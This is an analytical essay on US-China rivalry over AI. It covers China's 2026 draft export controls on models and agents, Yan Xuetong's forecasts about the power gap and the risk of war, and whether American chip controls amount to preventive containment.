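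Earlier that year China blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. According to the policy briefing *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, this suggests that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. The decision counts against Cai's claim that power has spread beyond the control of states. Manus operated at the application layer, where she thinks companies are most independent, but a government office could still decide who owned it.

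Chinese open models faced possible restrictions from both Beijing and Washington. In July 2026 the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on model weights, while Washington was considering limits on Chinese models entering the United States. Cai told Guancha.cn the next month that Washington might not need a formal ban, because it could use blacklists, procurement rules and legal liability to make Chinese models too risky for American companies.

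### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. They took public comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports at once, including those already in progress.

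Registration applies when a company sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use, or comes under foreign ownership or control. A takeover like that of Manus would therefore require registration if the company held a listed technology.

The AI rules depend partly on size and partly on use. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, explained them in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article on the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The numerical thresholds include 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and performance among the world's top ten. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country, whatever their size. Agent technology above a certain level would need a licence, and companies could not export it at all if it mainly served defence, critical infrastructure or core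 government work.

The exceptions are generous. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover deploying such models overseas. Technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. Companies would get nearly automatic licences to release new technology as open source, build their own data centres abroad, have chips made in foreign factories, or do joint research with foreign resources. According to 华尔街见闻, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week.

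The exceptions support Cai's view of interdependence better than the prohibitions do. Beijing chose not to obstruct the foreign chip production and data centres that its companies need, presumably because doing so would have hurt China. It also allowed open-source releases, on which much of Chinese AI's influence abroad depends.

The draft gives less support to her argument about shared risks. The ministry justified the controls partly by the danger that criminals or hostile groups might obtain AI that generates malicious code, and by the need to keep AI under human control. Americans have the same worries, but in this case the shared danger led one government to write its own list, which did not require the other's agreement. The spokesperson did call for cooperation with other countries and said that the list targeted none of them.

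The Chinese catalogue's effect on technical communities will depend on how officials use it. A nearly automatic licence is a small burden for a developer, but it gives the state a new point at which to intervene. Cai has described how American controls expanded under the Biden administration, which promised a "small yard, high fence" but kept adding chips, equipment, software and memory. The Chinese catalogue could grow in the same way, although the ministry says it will also remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

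Chinese analysts told Global Times, for *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), that the catalogue had to change because China, once mainly an importer of technology, now exports it too. This suggests that interdependence may not grow safer as it becomes more equal, because China can withhold more as it makes more of what others need.

### Evidence that could weigh the mechanisms

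Cai lists four ways AI strengthens the trap and four ways it weakens it, but never estimates how strong any of them is. Her conclusion that rivalry has "to some extent" outgrown the trap is therefore consistent with either a small rise in the risk of war or a large fall. The absence of a war so far doesn't show which is correct, since even a dangerous rivalry is usually peaceful in any given year.

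Qi Haotian of Peking University goes further in stating conditions. *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism", 2025) sorts international AI relations by how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it. High risks usually involve military uses, critical infrastructure or sensitive data, while commercial and social uses carry lower ones. Technical faults are easier to identify than slow, indirect effects. Qi derives four types of relationship from these two dimensions: regulatory control, joint development, racing and cautious isolation. The scheme still needs a way to measure risk, and Qi points out that governments perceive risk differently. But it implies that the same two countries will cooperate on some uses of AI and race on others, which readers can check.

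Cai's mechanisms would be easier to assess if the chance that a serious crisis begins were separated from the chance that it ends in war. Trade and professional contacts mostly affect whether a crisis begins, because they give governments time to think about the consequences, while opacity and the advantage of striking first mostly affect whether it ends in war. If interdependence halved the number of serious crises but faster weapons tripled the chance that each one led to war, the overall risk would rise by half, even though interdependence was working as Cai says. She warns that automated decisions could escalate a crisis faster than diplomats can respond.

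In 2016 Cai called the caution that nuclear weapons impose on governments the core guarantee against war. Nuclear weapons are not one of her eight mechanisms in 2025, but she does argue there that AI makes deterrence less stable, because hidden abilities are harder to judge than visible weapons. If she was right in 2016 about what keeps the peace, this effect should matter much more than the loss of a few research partnerships.

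Governments have concentrated their trade controls on chips and rare earths, where their economies are most entangled. If interdependence restrained them strongly, they would impose the fewest controls there. This is fairly strong evidence that dependence does not prevent economic coercion, but weak evidence about war. Internal records of a crisis would be better evidence about war, especially if they showed whether officials had held back from using force because of supply chains, nuclear weapons or something else.

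Researchers could measure misjudgment by comparing what each government believed about the other's AI with what later turned out to be true. If technical communities do what Cai claims, the errors should be smaller for open models than for secret systems. On shared risks, the useful evidence would be actions that put a country at a disadvantage, such as reporting a serious AI accident to a rival, which would reveal a weakness. Signing the Bletchley Declaration required neither country to give anything up.

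## Whether a narrower power gap lowers the risk of war

Cai describes forces for and against conflict but does not say which are stronger. Yan, by contrast, forecasts in *Inflection of History: International Configuration and Order 2025–2035* (December 2025) that competition between the United States and China will stay intense, but that the risk of direct war will fall as the power gap between them narrows. He summarised the argument in an article of 10 January 2026 and reviewed the English translation.

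### The steps of the argument

Yan expects China's military equipment to come closer to that of the United States in both quantity and quality. Each side could then do the other more harm, so both would take more care to avoid a war. But he also forecasts an intense arms race, because he thinks rivals close in strength are more eager to gain an advantage. He expects the race to make both governments more worried about war and more willing to talk about preventing it.

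Yan also argues that rivals' strategies depend on their relative strength. A much stronger rival tends to seek a quick victory and a weaker one to drag out the struggle, while rivals of similar strength tend to respond in kind. In trade, for example, China answered Trump's tariffs with proportionate measures in 2018 and with firm reciprocal ones in 2025. Yan expects the two countries' strategies to be more alike by 2035, so that each can infer the other's aims and tactics from its own. This would make a war caused by misread intentions less likely.

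The trade example gives this second argument little support. Yan says that Trump did not expect China's firm response in 2025, although China had already retaliated in 2018. Yan also says that the power gap was still large in 2025, so China was retaliating well before its power matched that of the United States.

Rivals can also understand each other's strategies well and still be in danger. In 1914 the German, French and Russian general staffs all planned to attack early, and each hurried because it knew the others would. If American and Chinese commanders both plan to cripple the other side's networks at the start of a war, knowing each other's plans will not calm them.

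Leaders can misread a single move even when they understand the overall strategy. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation cannot show how often this would happen in a real crisis. Officers who knew their counterparts would have a better chance of catching such a mistake, but Yan expects that military dialogue in 2035 may still take place only at senior levels. This gives some reason to doubt his forecast that misreading will become rarer.

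### The Soviet precedent

Yan cites the Cold War as evidence. He argues that the risk of war between the United States and the Soviet Union was higher in the early years and fell sharply once the two countries reached a relative strategic balance.

The Cuban missile crisis fits well with the idea that a narrower power gap lowers the risk of war. In 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the arsenals were roughly balanced, and no later crisis was as dangerous. But the two governments had also set up a hotline, signed arms control treaties and learned from the Cuban crisis. With only one case, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from parity.

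In an August 2026 column for the South China Morning Post, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel now at Tsinghua, attributes the Cold War's "long peace" more to luck than to design and points to several false nuclear alarms. One of the best known came in 1983, well after the United States and the Soviet Union had reached parity, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Parity had made a deliberate attack less attractive, but it did not prevent technical errors.

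The treaties mattered too, because they let each side check the other's numbers. In *What is nuclear order?*, Jiang Tianjiao (2026) argues that the nuclear order Washington and Moscow built has irreversibly ended and that no new one has replaced it. China and the United States could therefore reach a balance without the arrangements that made the Soviet-American balance easier to trust.

The Soviet Union matched the United States only in weapons, since its economy was always much smaller. The Cold War is therefore a good precedent for military parity but offers little evidence about what happens when a rising economy catches up with the leading one, the situation that worries power transition theorists.

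### The case for expecting more danger

Power transition theorists consider near-equality between two powers dangerous, so they would expect the coming decade to be riskier. Ling and Lv borrowed from the theory a threshold of 80 per cent of American power. If the gap narrows as Yan expects, China could pass that threshold in the same years that he thinks the danger will be falling.

Yan's view is closer to balance-of-power theory. As the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains, supporters of this theory expect parity to favour peace because they think a state is most likely to attack when nobody is strong enough to stop it.

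Both schools can accept that a war between equals has an uncertain result, though they differ over how leaders react to that uncertainty. Cautious leaders will hold back, but confident leaders on both sides may expect to win. If each government puts its chance of victory at 60 per cent, at least one is wrong, but they may not find out which until they fight.

Yan writes as if a smaller power gap would make both sides more cautious. But if the United States is stronger today, narrowing the gap would give Washington more to fear from a war and Beijing less. The United States would become less likely to attack China, but Beijing might be more tempted to use force against Taiwan, which Zhou Bo calls the only possible trigger for a direct conflict.

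Gao Zhikai believes in an "inevitable peace" between the two nuclear powers, China and the United States, but he thinks it depends on China being strong, its army being unbeatable, and Washington recognising both. He says that the American navy can no longer be sure of winning in the Taiwan Strait. He does not say what would then restrain Beijing, presumably because he does not think it needs restraining. Zhou Bo does give a reason for restraint. He says Beijing will set no deadline for unification while it believes it can unify peacefully. However, that belief depends on politics in Taipei, Washington and Beijing, and a narrower military gap does not preserve it.

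Yan has a better reply to the theory's assumption that the rising state is the one that dislikes the existing rules. He expects China to keep supporting economic globalisation, from which it has profited, while the United States continues to turn away from it. In *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 1)*, an interview translated by Thomas (2024), he said America's role in undermining liberal norms was among his biggest surprises of the previous decade. If China is fairly content with the economic order, it has less reason to fight over it. But it remains deeply dissatisfied about Taiwan and American alliances in Asia, and a war is much more likely to start over these than over tariff rules.

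### What nuclear weapons explain

Part of the disagreement arises because power transition theorists drew their main evidence from wars between states without nuclear weapons. Yan told Cankao Xiaoxi in 2018 that nuclear weapons could still prevent direct war between great powers, so these powers would rely more on sanctions. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, also expect the fear of mutual destruction to make changes in the balance of power more peaceful than in the past, and add that today's military technology favours defence. They do not rule out a large war over Taiwan, but think it unlikely to grow into a major war between China and the United States.

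But nuclear deterrence does not require parity. China and the United States can already destroy each other's cities. If this threat is what prevents war, it already does so, and a narrower gap in ships, aircraft or GDP would make little difference.

A larger Chinese arsenal could still make nuclear war less likely. A government with few nuclear weapons may be tempted to use them early in a crisis, for fear that a surprise attack would destroy them. With more weapons, it can wait. Zhou Bo notes that even if China reaches the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon expects by 2035, it will remain far behind the United States and Russia. That need not matter, since China only needs enough weapons to be sure that some would survive an attack. This argument is more convincing than Yan's general claim about a shrinking gap, but it applies only to nuclear forces and leaves a conventional war over Taiwan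 possible.

### Parity in AI

Yan's argument works best for weapons that both sides can see and that change slowly. It applies less well to AI because, as Cai argues, governments cannot easily observe each other's AI capabilities, and each may fear that its best chance to act is passing.

Gao's condition that Washington must recognise China's strength is hard to meet when that strength lies in software. Gao thinks that China's military parade of September 2025 should have taught Americans that they could not win a naval war. But parading missiles does not show the software that chooses their targets, and demonstrating that software might help a rival defend against it.

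The two sides also disagree about who is ahead. Gao says that China is at least level with the United States in AI and will probably overtake it, helped by its electricity supply, engineers and open models. He expects the whole world to see within two to five years that China's open-source approach is winning. The figures for compute, however, suggest a large American lead. The two assessments can't both be right. Two governments that each expect their position to improve with time have less reason to settle for parity, but a government that expects to win by waiting also has little reason to start a war.

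The speed of AI development is a further problem for Yan's argument, in which governments need time to adopt similar strategies and learn to read each other. The Americans and Soviets took about twenty years to reach their balance. The lead changed hands between the best American and Chinese models several times in little more than a year. If each lead lasted six months and an army needed five years to write a new doctrine and train its officers, the lead would change ten times before the army had finished.

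However, a lead on AI benchmarks does not by itself give a country a military lead, because armies take years to build new software into weapons. Nor does a slightly better model protect a country from nuclear retaliation. AI would threaten the balance if it let one side find the other's submarines and mobile missiles, or disable its command systems before it could retaliate.

He and colleagues recognise this exception. They say a "foolproof offensive capability" held by only one power or coalition could change their forecast, but think it unlikely soon because advanced technologies spread quickly. This is reasonable for models, which other developers often match within months, but less so for compute, which is spreading more slowly. The capability also would not have to be foolproof to cause trouble, since a government might act merely because it feared that its rival was about to acquire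 one.

### Yan's warning about Trump's second term

Yan does not expect the danger to fall steadily. He warns that Trump's "gangster-style extortion tactics" could turn economic competition into military conflict. He thinks Trump dares to use them because China is still much weaker, and that a later president facing a stronger China would return to more controlled competition. According to the South China Morning Post, the book also predicts that Trump's term could end with fewer than 20 official channels of dialogue between the two governments, down from more than 100 at the start of his first term.

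This was a change of emphasis from a 2024 interview, republished by Sinification as *Yan Xuetong on Trump, US-China and the World in 2034 (Part 1)*, in which Yan said Trump would be more careful than Biden to avoid a war over Taiwan. The two views are compatible, because a president can dislike war and still cause one by pushing too hard on trade. But they suggest that the president's character matters a great deal. The power gap was also large under Biden, who did not use the same tactics, so a large gap may permit extortion but does not explain why a president chooses it.

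Yan thinks that more presidents like Trump may follow, and that allies will stop trusting American policy to last more than four years. He also forecasts that the US-China rivalry will become "more certain and predictable". These views are hard to reconcile. He might answer that a strong China would force any president to behave in much the same way, but then America's allies would also have less reason to fear sudden changes.

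So far, Trump's second term has gone better than Yan feared. At the book's launch in January 2026, Yan was "not that optimistic" about Trump's planned visit to Beijing, recalling that Trump had started a trade war in 2018 soon after his previous visit. The new visit, in May, led to another summit in Washington in September. Phoenix Weekly reports that the two governments extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, set up boards for trade and investment, and agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side. The new channels make it less likely that the total will fall below 20, though Trump could still close them before his term ends in January 2029.

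Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua research center CISS, explained the improvement shortly before the September summit. He said Washington has learned that unlimited competition is expensive, while China feels more secure because of its technological breakthroughs and its ability to retaliate. This supports Yan's idea that a stronger China makes both sides more careful. It also suggests that Yan got the timing wrong, since he expected the change mainly after Trump. But Da's explanation relies on economic retaliation, so it does not show that a narrower military gap has the same effect. CISS still ranked tension in the Taiwan Strait first in its list of risks for 2026.

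### How Yan scored 82.3 per cent

In 2013 Yan published *Inertia of History*, a book of forecasts for the following ten years, and in January 2024 his institute held a seminar to assess them. He explained his score in an article that The East is Read translated as *Yan Xuetong: assessing a decade of predictions to inform future forecasts*.

Yan counted 298 predictions and set aside two for which he lacked data. He gave himself half a mark for predicting that China and the United States would have the most internet users, because India had overtaken the United States. He scored 243.5 out of 296, or 82.3 per cent. He considers a method sound if its accuracy is above 65 per cent, a valuable reference above 75 and close to practical use as it approaches 85. He does not say where these thresholds come from. He compares his result with weather forecasts, which he says are about 90 per cent accurate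 two days ahead and 70 per cent four days ahead.

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. In a place where it rains one day in twenty, someone who always forecasts a dry day will be right 95 per cent of the time. If 200 of Yan's 296 predictions were so safe that any informed person would have got them right, he scored 43.5 out of the other 96, or 45 per cent. Many of the predictions may also depend on the same trend. If China's economy grows, forecasts about its trade, defence budget and world ranking can all come true.

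Forecasters who score themselves have to decide what counts as a prediction and whether a vague one came true. Mark Leonard and Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations gave their 2023 forecasts 7 out of 10 in *Ten foreign policy predictions for 2024*. The two scores don't show who forecasts better, because the questions, periods and markers were all different. A fairer test would have outsiders mark both sets against a simple rule, such as assuming that existing trends continue.

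Yan publishes predictions with dates, scores them himself and admits his mistakes, which few scholars do. His account of the mistakes is more useful than his overall score. He was better at predicting the relative strength of the major powers than at predicting what their leaders would do. He blamed national pride for his overestimates of China's growth. He had also expected Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to seek better relations with China as it grew stronger, but they became less cooperative. His score therefore gives little support to his new forecasts about alignment and war, which depend on leaders' choices.

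Yan has also reversed his assumption about the power gap. At the January 2024 seminar, he said the gap between China and the United States might widen over the next ten years, as Orange Wang reported in *China's strength gap with the US will widen as competition deepens*. Two years later, his forecast of a lower risk of war depended on the gap narrowing. Trump's return may explain the change, since Yan expects the gap in power and status to shrink during Trump's second term. But if Yan was right in 2024, his reasoning implies that American presidents will still be tempted to bully China in 2035.

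Yan also argues that a prediction matching mainstream opinion is worth little even if it comes true. His new forecast is not far from that opinion, since other Chinese scholars already expect a long contest without a decisive result. Wang and Jiang call it a comprehensive, long-term strategic stalemate, and Diao Daming of Renmin University told the 2024 seminar that he expected a stalemate some time after 2028, according to Global Times' *Based on historical inertia, how will international relations develop?* (2024). Yan's claim that parity will reduce the risk of war is more distinctive, but ten years of peace would not prove it.

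### The predictions for 2035

Yan expects America's "strategic credibility" to be lower than China's by 2035. Allies treated Trump's first term as an exception, but his re-election taught them that such a president could always return. By contrast, Yan thinks that even countries on bad terms with China will see its policy as more consistent. He expects the major powers to align as follows:

| Country | Position in 2035 | Change since 2024 |
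|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firmly on China's side | More hostile to the United States |
| Russia | China is its main strategic partner | Less hostile to the United States |
| France and Germany | Fairly neutral between the two | Looser military cooperation with Washington |
| Japan | Relies on the United States for security and on China economically | Closer to the middle |
| India | Leans toward the United States | Less willing to help contain China |
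| Britain | Leans toward the United States | Less willing to help contain China |

These forecasts are for dates years away, but some of the predicted changes are already visible. According to Fudan University's review of 2025, Trump sought better relations with Russia, which fits Yan's forecast of less hostility between Washington and Moscow. Brazil's relations with Washington worsened in July 2025, when Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. But both developments happened before the book was published, so Yan deserves little credit for predicting them.

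Japan has so far become less friendly to China. CISS ranked a structural worsening of relations between the two countries as the second-greatest risk of 2026, and listed Japan's deeper involvement among the dangers over Taiwan. Yan may still be right that Japan will become friendlier by 2035 as China grows stronger, but this is one of the forecasts he got wrong last time.

The forecasts for India and Britain are difficult to check because both countries already lean toward the United States. Only their willingness to help contain China would have to change, and Yan's summary gives no way to measure that willingness or US credibility. A good early test of credibility would be whether the president who takes office in 2029 keeps the commitments Trump leaves in place, and whether allies expect the following president to do the same.

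The final scoring will be even harder because most of the predictions, in the translation that Yan reviewed, are worded with "may", so almost no outcome could prove them wrong. Lu and Sha argued in a 2021 article that international relations theory can support only probabilistic predictions. If so, forecasters should state the probability, as Wang Jisi did in December 2025. The South China Morning Post reported that Wang saw an 80 per cent chance of Xi visiting the United States in 2026 if Trump went to China as planned in April. Trump went a month late, and Xi visited in September, earlier than Wang had thought likely.

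Trade offers the clearest test of Yan's forecasts because governments publish trade figures every year. He thinks other major powers may trade more with China than with the United States by 2035. In his previous book, he failed to predict that the United States would become India's largest trading partner.

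## American technology controls as preventive containment

Yan's forecasts for 2035 depend on China continuing to close the gap with the United States. Many Chinese scholars think American technology controls exist to prevent this. If they are right, the controls are a form of preventive containment, which means holding back a rival's growth now because one expects the rival to be stronger later.

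### Prevention without war

The idea of preventive containment comes from research on preventive war, in which a state attacks because it would rather fight now than later, when it expects to be weaker. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), traced the motive to leaders' belief that their military power is declining relative to a rising adversary's, and their fear of the consequences. The motive depends on how fast they expect to decline, how far behind they expect to fall and how likely they think a future war is. Levy distinguished prevention, which addresses a threat expected over the next few years or decades, from pre-emption, in which a state strikes first because it believes it will be attacked within days or weeks.

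War is only the most extreme way to act on the preventive motive. Walker's dissertation, *Strategies of Prevention*, argues that a dominant state facing a rising challenger has a range of choices between war and doing nothing. According to Military Strategy Magazine, most declining states have built up their own strength, for instance by buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers.

Building up one's own strength is ordinary competition because it leaves the rival free to grow, whereas containment restricts the rival. Qiu Jing (2023) describes an American law that did both in *数字时代中美价值观竞争透视*, an article on the contest over values in the digital age. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 competed with China by offering about $52.7 billion to bring chip production to the United States. It also limited what the companies that took the money could invest in China, which is closer to containment.

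A narrow security control keeps a particular item from a particular user because of what that user might do with it. One can distinguish it from preventive containment by asking whether Washington would still want the control if China were poor and growing slowly, and whether it would lift the control if the buyer proved that the use was civilian. If both answers are no, the control is preventive. Washington keeps the ingredients of nerve gas from countries much weaker than China, so that control is narrow.

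American law blurs this distinction. As Cai and Wang Biye (2025) point out in *Strategy of U.S. Tech-war Toward China*, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats American leadership in technology and manufacturing as necessary for national security. Once leadership counts as security, officials can honestly describe almost any preventive measure as a security control.

### From Huawei to rented computing

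In her August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai divided American policy into three stages: Trump's first term, Biden's term and Trump's second. The table lists Washington's stated reasons alongside Chinese interpretations. The first three interpretations are Cai's, and the last comes from the Fudan University research center where she is deputy director.

| Measure | Washington's stated reason | Chinese reading |
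|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Huawei broke sanctions on Iran and threatens American security | Washington now treats Chinese technology as a security problem |
| Chip controls, 2022–24 | Advanced chips help China build weapons and abuse human rights | Washington wants to limit how capable China's AI can become |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Allies and partners should use American AI | Washington wants to dominate the world's AI ecosystem |
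| Licences for H200 chips, 2026 | American companies can sell some chips while the country keeps its lead | Washington wants the Chinese market but fears that China will catch up |

The Huawei listing was fairly narrow at first. It required American suppliers to get a licence before selling to one company, which prosecutors had accused of evading sanctions on Iran. Cai describes the restrictions of that period as "point-by-point". But Washington kept widening them. In 2024 it withdrew licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei, after Huawei launched a laptop with an Intel chip and AI features. The alleged sanctions evasion does little to explain a ban on laptop chips five years later, so by then the policy was at least partly preventive.

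The chip controls of October 2022 fit the definition of preventive containment best. They covered the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and they applied to China as a whole, so a hospital needed a licence just as an army laboratory did. Shortly before they appeared, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Cai says that the first Trump administration mainly asked who might obtain a technology, while Biden's asked what limits China's capability. Sullivan's words support this reading and that of Zhao Minghao (2023), who in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* likewise thinks that the controls aim to widen the American lead in chips and slow China's industry.

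Biden's officials meant their "small yard, high fence" policy to confine strict controls to a few critical technologies, but the controls kept expanding. Bateman had warned in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), months before the main chip controls, that Washington was more likely to restrict too much than too little. Such controls are hard to keep narrow, because any government that wants to keep a technology from a capable rival has to close the gaps the rival finds. Their expansion therefore does not prove an intention to contain China.

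The AI Action Plan of July 2025 focuses mostly on competition. It aims to export everything from American chips to technical standards to allies and partners. Cai sees it as the start of the third stage, in which Washington also tries to win over the rest of the world and relies more on presidential discretion and deal-making.

The chip sales of 2026 are the hardest measure to explain as containment, because a government trying to hold back Chinese AI as much as possible would not have allowed them. Rules issued in January permit some sales to China if the US government receives a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy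 up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. That could total 750,000 chips, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Washington still wants to prevent rivals from using its best technology to overtake it. After the May summit Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to "a country that could reverse ...". The center therefore seems right to read the H200 licences as a compromise.

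In November 2026 Washington tightened its chip export rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the existing controls on physical exports did not cover. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of chips reaching unauthorised users. The Commerce Department said the rule closes a way around existing restrictions, so it serves the same preventive purpose as they do.

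Wang Jisi had predicted this continuity in December 2025, when he said that the new US National Security Strategy was less hostile in tone but that American policy was still containment, "not only from a geopolitical perspective, but also from a geoeconomic perspective", according to the South China Morning Post. The document treated economic and technological weaknesses as matters of national security. It also mentioned Taiwan eight times, which Wang attributed partly to the island's importance as a chip producer. But Wang found the Trump administration's strategy hard to define, and the H200 licences that followed within months are an example of this difficulty.

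### Why Washington does it

Cai and Wang Biye are the most explicit in describing American motives as preventive. They draw on the American theorist Robert Gilpin's argument that a declining hegemon may launch a preventive war to save its position, and conclude that Washington is using "preventive measures" in technology for the same purpose. They note that China's GDP rose from 40 to 64 per cent of America's between 2010 and 2023. Over the same period, China went from filing fewer patent applications than the United States to filing nearly three times as many.

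The timing does not fit perfectly, because by Yan's figures China's GDP was nearly 70 per cent of America's in 2022, so China was slipping back while Washington was tightening the chip controls. Cai and Wang Biye could answer that Washington fears China's technology more than its GDP. But patent applications are a poor measure of technological strength, because a minor invention counts as much as a major one.

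Cai and Wang Biye also sort American policy by strategies borrowed from military theory. They class limits on investment and research exchanges as attrition, closing markets to Chinese companies as punishment, export controls as denial, and technology alliances as a "risk" strategy that threatens China with isolation. This scheme covers a great deal of policy but mixes prevention with coercion. A state that uses punishment or risk normally wants the other side to concede something, and stops once it does. The only concession they suggest is that China drop out of the competition. No Chinese government would accept that, so if they are right about the motive, Beijing has little to negotiate about.

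Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping (2026), in *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, also stress American sensitivity to China's rise. As evidence, they say Biden vowed never to let China's economy overtake America's while he was president. In 2021 Biden did say that China would not become the world's leading country "on my watch", but he said this was because the United States would keep growing. The 2025 news story they cite has a headline predicting that China "will never surpass" the United States. A promise to outgrow a rival is ordinary competition, so Sullivan's remark about chips is much better evidence for their case.

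Domestic politics is a second explanation. Wang Honggang and Jiang observe that containing China is one of the few aims both American parties share, and that politicians find toughness on China useful in elections. Cai gives a small example from Utah, where someone linked local opponents of a data centre to China, an allegation later conceded to have no evidence. But public opinion alone would not produce steadily tighter controls. Wang Honggang and Jiang add that Americans care more about their own economy and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and that their opinion of China has improved somewhat.

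Domestic politics better explains why the controls are inconsistent. In Cai's account, the Pentagon plans for the worst case, while the Commerce Department also worries about American companies' sales. Nvidia wants to keep selling less advanced chips to China, and Anthropic supports strict controls. Cai warns against assuming that any department, including the Treasury, is always moderate.

Events in November 2026 supported her view. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. A government pursuing a strategy of prevention would not normally delay restrictions to protect diplomatic relations.

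Qiu offers a third explanation, which covers how Washington justifies its controls as well as why it imposes them. Qiu thinks Washington fears for its technological lead, feels politically insecure at home and dislikes the appeal of China's way of using technology. Values are secondary in setting Washington's goals but important in defending them afterwards. By accusing China of "digital authoritarianism", Washington gains the "moral power" to exclude Chinese companies. Excluding them strengthens American companies, which gives Washington more influence over data and technical standards.

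As evidence of double standards, Qiu points out that Washington objected little when India cut off internet access in Kashmir for 550 days. This shows that Washington applies its values selectively, but not that the values are insincere, since governments often treat friendly states more leniently.

Trump's second term is a better test of Qiu's view that values were not the main motive for the chip controls. Wang Honggang and Jiang note that Trump has little interest in Biden's talk of democracy against autocracy, but the controls have largely survived. This supports Qiu's view, but it also suggests that Washington needs values less as a justification than Qiu thought, at least at home, where national security has been enough.

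### Whether containment works

Chinese scholars often argue that containment is bound to fail. Liu Jin (2024), in *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点*, judged that Biden's technology strategy could not fully achieve its goals and that its costs were outgrowing its benefits. The first judgment is a modest claim, since few policies fully achieve their goals.

Wang Honggang and Jiang argue more broadly that the United States and China have entered a long "strategic stalemate" (战略相持). They take the term from Mao's 1938 essay *On Protracted War*, where it describes the stage in which Japan could no longer conquer China but China could not yet win. In their view, both countries are now so large that neither can defeat the other quickly, even if they are not equally strong and even though the United States mostly attacks and China mostly defends. They expect the stalemate to last for decades. They also argue that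 slowing a rival's development will not solve America's core problems, and that repairing its own economy and institutions would do more.

This is sensible advice, but it does not show that containment fails. A declining power that wants to stay ahead may be content with a stalemate. The term could also alarm American readers, because in Mao's essay the stalemate comes before China's counter-offensive. Some Chinese scholars object to it for that reason. Wang Honggang and Jiang reply that a borrowed word need not keep its original meaning.

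Whether the controls work depends on whether their purpose is to slow China, preserve an American lead or keep allies on Washington's side, since success at one does not guarantee the others.

The evidence that the controls have slowed China is fairly strong. Cai and Wang Biye report that Huawei's revenue in the Americas fell by a third between 2019 and 2023, and that its smartphones dropped from second place worldwide to outside the top five. Yang's *Dynamic Precision Export Control* says that DeepSeek's R2 model was delayed partly by American export rules and chip shortages, and partly by Beijing's pressure to use Huawei's processors. Yang advocates export controls, but Cai, who does not, also names advanced chips as China's most conspicuous bottleneck, which is consistent with the compute figures.

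The controls may have slowed Chinese AI development even though Kimi K3 came close to the frontier. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them.

It is also unclear whether pressure makes China stronger. Wang Honggang and Jiang write that China has grown stronger the more Washington pressed it. Cai, who is more careful, expects higher costs at first, then more Chinese substitutes for American products, and a real leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. She says the pressure could entrench the gap if Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work or make poor substitutes. According to the center at Fudan, Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 per cent of shipments in China in 2025. But blocking Nvidia would raise that share even if Chinese factories produced no more than before.

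The best evidence of a backfire is that Nvidia had delivered no H200 chips to China by late May 2026. Trump said that the Chinese "want to develop their own", while the center blamed the American conditions, which raised fears of tampering and hidden access. Either way, Beijing was reluctant to depend on American chips even when Washington was willing to sell them. Washington had lost some of its influence over China's choices, but China's caution also slowed it down further, because it went without the chips.

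The controls have done more to preserve the American lead in compute than in models, as one would expect, since they apply mainly to hardware. Chinese developers can make up some of the difference by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Before the May summit, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of distilling American models in "industrial-scale campaigns". If the accusation is right, chip controls alone cannot protect a lead in models.

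Controls also cost American companies money. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20 per cent to about 5 per cent, though partly because its sales elsewhere have grown. Cai and Wang Biye warn that such losses could eventually weaken American technology companies. So far, the United States has kept its lead in AI chips.

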